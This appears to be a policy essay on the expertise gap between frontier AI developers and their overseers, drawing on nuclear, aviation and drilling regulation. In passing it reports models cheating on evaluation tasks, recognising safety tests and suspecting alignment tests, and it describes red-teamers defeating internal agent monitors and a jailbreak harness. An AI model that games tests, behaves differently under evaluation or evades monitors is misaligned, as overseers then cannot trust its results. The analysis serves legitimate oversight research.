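Assessors who share an office with a developer's staff may come to see its problems the way the staff do. The NRC limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant for this reason. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can address an assessor's financial interests or hopes of a job at the company. But an assessor without those conflicts can still start to think like the staff.

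METR's record so far is fairly reassuring. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that the section on AI systems doing AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR doubted the evidence from a survey of Anthropic's staff, as it had in its March review of the Opus 4.6 report. Working closely with Anthropic had evidently not made METR agree with it, although a few weeks' work is a much weaker test of independence than a year in the same office.

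Some of OpenAI's assessors have closer ties to the company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. That work gives Apollo's team useful experience, but it also means they will be judging models from a company whose methods they helped test.

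Assessors can also inherit a company's mistakes by using its tools. If they read only the transcripts that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, they will miss whatever the monitors missed, even if they are otherwise independent. METR's agreement addresses this by letting the group sample training records and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models it reviews.

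### Results so far

Few results had appeared by late November 2026. METR published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, after gaining employee-level access. But it is unclear from METR's list of publications whether the six embedded staff contributed to either review, so the reviews aren't yet evidence of how much the new access helped.

The best evidence about OpenAI comes from an exercise METR reported on 22 October, before the company announced its embedded assessors. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents inside the company, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that two skilled outsiders could find weaknesses in one important system, but it doesn't show how many they missed, and they already knew to examine that system.

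## Whether the gap is wider for frontier AI

The FAA's engineers knew less about the 737 MAX than Boeing's did, and inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico knew less about deepwater drilling than the companies they inspected. Outsiders who check Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are in a similar position, but the expertise gap may be larger in AI, or harder to close with the methods that have worked in older industries.

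Researchers often compare AI with these industries. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the fields differ, because a difference can explain why something that worked for reactors would fail for AI.

### What the developer has

Much of what an overseer needs to know about nuclear reactors is public, such as how steel corrodes and the results of decades of experiments. The NRC can simulate a plant on its own computers from the operator's description. No description of an AI model is detailed enough for an overseer to reproduce it this way, because its behaviour depends on weights that the developer adjusts during training. To test the model, an overseer needs access to the weights or to a service that runs them. To find out why the model behaves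 as it does, the overseer may also need the training data and records.

Training a model comparable to a frontier company's would cost far more than overseers can afford. The NRC could not have built a full-size reactor to experiment on either, but researchers learned a lot from a small one in Idaho. Overseers can similarly train and study small AI models, though some dangerous abilities may appear only in large ones.

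Testing a large model thoroughly is expensive too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK institute on a simulated computer network, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget tested. An evaluator who can't afford long runs will therefore underestimate some models.

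Most of this gap is a difference in access to information, which legislators can reduce. Aviation and nuclear regulators can demand an operator's records. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of AI models had no more access than an ordinary user. The European Commission has since gained the power to demand a model and its source code.

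A developer also learns how to get the most out of a model by building it. On OpenAI's simulated networks, for example, GPT-5.5 does better when its harness condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the details it needs. A tester with a simpler harness would record a lower score and might not know why. OpenAI now advises evaluators on setting up its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex. This helps, but evaluators who follow the advice depend on the developer's idea of what the model can do at its best.

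Outsiders have still done some of this work very well. The UK institute's testers used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness reused one jailbreak throughout long sessions, and it worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first result suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks and cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Outsiders can learn elicitation, and the developer's advantage is greatest when a model is new.

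### Pay, movement and the number of firms

Overseers in several older industries also paid less than the companies they checked, but in AI the difference can be tenfold, too large for an ordinary pay rise to close. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that governments can attract people with public service and the chance to make important decisions. The UK institute can offer public service, but it has no power to decide whether a company may release a model.

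Experts have joined anyway. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central government regulator but concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired able people, so he does not list recruitment among the problems unique to governments. It is harder to tell whether they will stay.

People move between developers, government institutes and private evaluators, taking their skills with them. Similarly, the NRC could hire people who had run reactors in the navy. But knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of a 1967 aircraft, so experience with earlier versions remained useful for decades. Ball points out that many rules did not account for developers' switch to "reasoning" models, which they train heavily after the initial training stage, even though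 officials had written those rules shortly before. Someone who left a developer just before the switch would have missed it too.

Brundage and colleagues want a common safeguard, cooling-off periods, for people who move in either direction between companies and auditors. Waiting a year before joining an auditor would make a former OpenAI engineer more independent, but the engineer's knowledge would be a year out of date.

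Overseers of frontier AI have few companies to watch, so Ball thinks a government can follow frontier development without a massive increase in staff. By contrast, the Gulf of Mexico had one offshore inspector for about every 55 facilities in 2010. If the UK institute divided its 100 or so technical staff among six developers, each would get about 17, not far below the 24 engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing. That figure overstates the institute's capacity because its staff also do research. Even a single company can produce more records than people can read, as the Hugging Face investigators found.

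*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper by a former chief scientist of BP, describes frontier AI development as the work of hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries. An overseer that watched only the leading companies would miss most of those institutions.

### Speed, standards and statistics

The FAA spent almost a decade reviewing the MAX-7. Ball says AI developers make small changes to a model's weights almost every week, some announced as new features and others more like bug fixes. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report took about ten weeks. At Ball's rate, a model could change about ten times during such a review.

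Many of these changes probably don't affect safety, but the overseer has to find out which ones do. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds shows how much one change can matter, and the FAA missed it for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. The speed of change probably widens the expertise gap more than anything else, since even an agency with good people can have too little time to understand each model.

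Older industries also have more settled standards. Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a hazardous failure won't happen more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and Britain counts leaks from its offshore platforms every year. Standards for AI evaluations are still new, and developers usually agree terms with each evaluator in a confidential contract. To check their own list of risks, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The database shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody has counted the uses that caused no harm.

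Developers lack these statistics too, but the lack of standards hurts the overseer more, because an official needs grounds to refuse approval. The engineers who reviewed BP's plans for Macondo had no rule for the negative-pressure test, so they could not reject a bad test procedure for violating one.

### Thousands of copies

Testers can run an AI model thousands of times on the same task, and a dangerous action in a simulated network harms no one. Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors is harder to test, because nobody can deliberately cause a thousand reactor accidents to see how often it works.

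Repeated testing can reveal moderately rare faults, but it soon becomes too expensive for very rare ones. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an overseer who sees none in 3,000 runs can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. To show by the same method that the rate is below one in 10 million, the overseer would need 30 million clean runs.

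This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. In a test reported by OpenAI, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores could lead the company to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs, which left out the threat. The correct answers are reassuring, but they would be better evidence if the model had not suspected a test.

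If a model recognised four tests in five and behaved well in those, only 600 of the 3,000 runs would be informative, and the overseer could rule out only misbehaviour rates above one run in 200. If the model recognised every test that gave it an opportunity to do something dangerous, extra runs would add no information.

Operators in older industries also behaved differently when someone was watching. Some offshore crews stopped work until the inspectors had left. Unlike a drilling rig, an AI model may itself behave differently in a test, even if no one at the company intends it. This can mislead the developer too, but the developer can compare test results with records of how customers and employees use the model, which an outside tester usually can't do.

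### Open-weight models and AI assistants

By the UK institute's measure, leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as anything no more than a year behind the best, so these open-weight models probably qualify, at least on cyber tasks. Aviation regulators have never had a near-equal of the latest airliner to take apart every few months, but an outsider can download one of these models, remove its safeguards, train it further and study its internal workings without asking anyone.

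Studying open-weight models gives outsiders valuable practice, but it does not tell them what a particular closed model will do. Two models with similar scores may have different faults if their developers trained them differently. Open-weight models also arrive months after comparable closed ones, when the closed model's developer has probably already decided whether to release it. Outsiders will continue to get these models only if other companies keep publishing their weights.

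Developers can use their strongest models for research before anyone else has access to them, which could widen the gap. Suppose that AI tools double a researcher's output every year, and that overseers get tools as good as the developer's internal ones six months late. The developer's researchers would then get about 1.4 times as much of a boost from their tools as overseers do. That ratio would stay the same as the tools improved, as long as the delay didn't change. With a two-year delay, the ratio would be four. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that overseers should care more about how late they get good tools than about how good the developer's tools are.

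Ball argues that nobody can govern AI well without using it. But he doubts that governments will adopt new tools quickly, because public agencies tend to adopt technology late for legal, bureaucratic and cultural reasons. The UK institute's use of Codex is a counterexample, although one small and unusual agency doesn't disprove his point. AI assistants can also mislead their users, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. And an overseer that uses a developer's model to examine the same developer could inherit its blind spots.

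| Factor | Reactors, rigs and aircraft | Frontier AI | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the system and its records | Regulators usually have legal powers | Mostly voluntary outside the EU | Wider, but laws could change this |
| Skill at elicitation | No close equivalent | Developers know their new models best | Somewhat wider, especially at first |
| Pay | Industry often pays more | Developers may pay ten times as much | Wider, though some experts still join |
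| Speed of change | Years for a new design | Small updates almost weekly | Much wider |
| Standards and statistics | Many established rules and counts | Few of either | Wider, though developers lack them too |
| Behaviour under test | People may act differently | The model may as well | Somewhat wider; mostly a shared problem |
| Developers' own use of AI | No close equivalent | Developers get the best tools first | Wider if the delay grows |
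| Repeated testing | Dangerous or expensive | Thousands of runs are possible | Narrower for faults that tests can show |
| Comparable systems to study | Rare | Open-weight models follow within months | Narrower |
| Movement of skilled people | Depends on the industry | Frequent | Narrower while their knowledge is fresh |
| Overseers' use of AI | Little | Growing | Narrower if they can check its work |
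| Number of companies | From one manufacturer to hundreds of sites | A few leading developers | Narrower |

On balance, the gap is wider for frontier AI. Access is the larger problem today, because most overseers can see only what the developer agrees to show them. If laws gave them access, speed would still be a problem. The UK institute's record suggests that outsiders can acquire at least some of the skills.

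### When the developer doesn't know either

These comparisons assume that the developer understands its models better than the overseer does. On some of the most important questions, nobody understands the models well. Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and arguably do not understand most of how they work or how to control them. Koonin also describes large models as opaque even to their builders.

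When the operator and the overseer both understand a technology poorly, the overseer is at less of a disadvantage, but the technology is more dangerous because more hazards escape them both. Suppose that in a mature industry the operator finds 95% of hazards and the overseer finds 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, of the hazards. Now suppose that in a young industry the operator finds 50% and the overseer 40%. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 10, but, again assuming independence, both miss 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which is fifteen times the share missed in the mature industry.

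The overseer also makes a bigger difference in the young industry, where it reduces the share of missed hazards from 50% to 30%, compared with 5% to 2% in the mature one. An overseer that knows little can therefore be most useful when the operator doesn't know much more.

The value of an overseer's check depends on the overseer and the developer making different mistakes. If neither has a method for detecting a hidden goal in a model, both will miss it, and the overseer's check will add nothing. A second team is more likely to help if it uses different tests or methods, such as studying a model's internal workings while the developer studies its answers. Hiring more people to repeat the developer's tests would help much less.

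Companies in older industries also failed to understand their systems. It is not clear that anyone at Boeing understood how MCAS, a false sensor reading and a startled crew would interact. But engineers could have worked this out with existing methods if someone had brought the right people together. Nobody yet has a reliable method for predicting what an AI model will do in conditions outside its training. Koonin therefore wants governments to fund interpretability research, which examines what a model has learned and how it represents that knowledge. He argues that companies invest too little in it because much of the benefit goes to others.

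Until that research succeeds, overseers will have to make some decisions without knowing the answer. Japan's nuclear regulator did this when it refused to let Tsuruga restart because the company could not rule out an active fault. The regulator did not have to prove that the fault was active. Rost observes that a regulator can also order a company to shut down a system without understanding how the system works inside.

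If developers bear the burden of proof, a strict standard would block every frontier model, because an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Lawmakers would have to say how much uncertainty they will accept, which could depend on what a model can do and who will use it. This choice is political as well as technical, so a developer's greater expertise doesn't entitle it to decide alone.

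### Supervisors, private auditors or both

Wills treats the gap as a reason for government supervision instead of an objection to it. He uses "supervision" to mean that officials have broad powers to get information from a company and discretion over what to do with it. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal documents, interview staff at any level and can require changes when they see something worrying. Wills suggests banning companies from training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Officials could begin with informal advice and later delay a release or revoke a licence.

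He argues that this suits industries in which companies know more than the government, because supervisors learn by doing the job and don't have to write the right rules in advance. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, is more cautious. It argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation would work, the aim is important enough to outweigh the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim.

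Wills lists aviation and nuclear power among the industries where supervision is well established, but both have also had some of its worst failures. The FAA had the authority to examine MCAS properly, and officials at Japan's old nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about tsunamis. Powers like these let supervisors learn, but only if they stay long enough and have time to study what they receive. Using discretion also demands more of them than enforcing a fixed rule. An official who can't follow a developer's argument can still enforce a deadline, but will struggle to judge whether a new safeguard is good enough.

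Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when companies can offer them much higher salaries. Koonin sees merit in supervision but doubts that governments could enforce it. Banks can't escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its model. However, a large developer would find it expensive to give up a major market or the revenue from its best model. Koonin's objection is stronger against using supervision to control AI worldwide, which he says no single country can do.

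Ball would rather have private bodies do the checking. Government would authorise and oversee several of them, and developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a private body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models. Ball thinks competition between these bodies would produce better methods than a government monopoly. He also expects Congress to underfund a public regulator. His example is the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips, which lacks the money and computer systems it needs despite support from both parties.

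Events since 2025 partly support him. METR has raised commitments worth several times what Congress gave the US testing centre for 2026. But Britain has funded its institute generously, so underfunding seems to depend on the government, and a parliament can fund a capable overseer if it wants one.

Private checking brings its own conflicts of interest, because if developers choose which body certifies them, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but the government would still need people who could recognise a poor certificate. America's private nuclear reviewers are not a clear precedent for the plan, because their influence depended partly on the NRC's power to shut down a plant.

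Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. They think most governments would struggle to retain enough experts and keep up with the industry, and that dividing the work would prevent any one institution from controlling AI oversight. Their auditors would see training records, model internals and company decisions, and would interview staff. They argue that public disclosure would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and interpreting the rest takes expertise.

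They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level. At the second, auditors have deeper access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale is helpful because it shows how much an audit depends on the operator's honesty. A deception like the one at Hamaoka could pass an audit at the lowest level, so such an audit does not prove that a company has been truthful.

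The paper's long list of contributors includes people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would benefit from more demand for audits. It also includes Ball, although the paper says contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. The paper itself warns about how auditors are paid. The auditors who failed to expose huge frauds at Enron and Wirecard depended on a small number of large clients. Frontier AI has only a few potential clients, so this dependence would be hard to avoid if developers paid their own auditors.

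The case for private auditors is strongest where they add people and methods that the government lacks, and weaker as a reason to do without public experts. Brundage and colleagues want government to set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors, and officials could not do either well without understanding the work. Hatz describes one division of labour from the literature she reviewed, in which private auditors would check companies' security and management while a public body took part directly in tests of the most dangerous abilities.

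### Whether disclosure still helps

All these proposals assume that an overseer can learn something useful from what it sees. Rost argues that this stops being true at some point. He orders six oversight arrangements by how far the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. At one end is software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if the maker had to disclose it.

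Rost thinks disclosure fails in two situations. In the first, a model detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour, so an overseer with full access to its weights and training records may still be unable to predict what it will do elsewhere. In the second, a company writes its own safety standards, tests itself against them and interprets the results. Publishing more documents would not help much in the second case, because nobody outside the company has the authority to challenge them.

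Overseers can't reliably predict how a frontier model will behave, but this is largely shared ignorance, since the developer can't either. The lack of independent oversight is a separate problem. It would exist even if every model were simple, and legislators can fix it by creating an overseer with its own staff and powers.

Hamaoka also complicates Rost's account. He says that this kind of strategic behaviour in a low-capability case would count against his theory. The reactor there was passive, but Chubu's staff changed how they selected data in response to the regulator's demands. Strategic resistance to oversight is therefore older than advanced AI, although an AI model may add to it without the company's knowledge.

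Rost also claims that an inspector must be as capable as an AI system to verify its capabilities, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges. This is too strong, because testers can see that a model has broken into a simulated network even if they couldn't have done it themselves. But his warning is well founded for the harder task of establishing what a model can't do or has chosen not to show.

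His ratings deserve some caution because he assigned them alone, to six cases, and presents the results as hypotheses. The arrangements for overseeing the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest, so he can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of poor institutions. American regulation of AI medical devices came out best, with only one of six ratings below adequate. The regulator has legal powers and long experience, and most of the devices are narrow enough for its staff to assess.

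### Which remedies carry over

The studies of domestic safety regulation that Hatz reviewed are fairly optimistic about borrowing from older industries. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, which amounts to a safety case. Anthropic's risk reports already resemble safety cases. For this to be effective oversight, it would need an overseer that can reject a developer's case and assessors who look for what the case leaves out. The calculations would also have to be less precise than those for an oil platform, because nobody has reliable figures for how often models fail.

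A safety case for AI would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. Routine updates could be handled as American medical regulators handle them for AI devices. The manufacturer agrees a plan in advance for how its device may change, and only changes outside the plan need a new review. An AI developer could agree similar limits on new tools, abilities and uses. The overseer would have to test whether each update stayed within them, since small changes could add up to a large one.

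Resident supervision suits frontier AI well because so much of the relevant knowledge is inside the company. But embedded evaluators get their access by contract, whereas the NRC's resident inspectors have a legal right to it. To do a comparable job, evaluators would need access that the developer couldn't withdraw, freedom to talk to employees, outside colleagues who could analyse their findings, and a limit on how long they stay.

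Confirmatory analysis may work better for AI than for reactors when the question is what a model can do. The overseer can run the model itself, try its own harness and repeat the test many times. This requires a secure copy or reliable remote access, enough computing power, and a version without safeguards. Confirmatory analysis is less useful for finding out how training produced a behaviour, because repeating the training would be too expensive. Overseers could instead ask for copies of the model saved at different stages of training and test them to find when the behaviour first appeared.

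Of the remedies borrowed from other industries, delegation needs the most care. Developers already do most of the testing, and an overseer will probably have to accept some of their results. Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning against too much self-certification. A workable version would let the overseer choose which tests to repeat, protect employees who report problems, and take back delegated work when the company does it badly.

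Accident investigators could use AI agents' transcripts much as they use flight recorders. The developer holds the transcripts and can choose which to share. Investigators would need the power to secure all of them quickly. They would also need an agreed list of incidents that companies must report. One study in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events count, to avoid arguing about it after an accident.

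Peer review by rival companies would be harder to arrange. American nuclear operators shared their mistakes because another accident could have hurt them all, and a major AI accident might have the same effect on developers. But AI developers compete much more directly for customers and staff. They also risk breaking competition law if they exchange information among themselves, so Ball thinks they need a trusted intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. For the agreement to resemble the nuclear industry's system, experienced engineers from one developer would have to inspect another's models and report their findings, and a regulator would have to be ready to act if the company ignored them.
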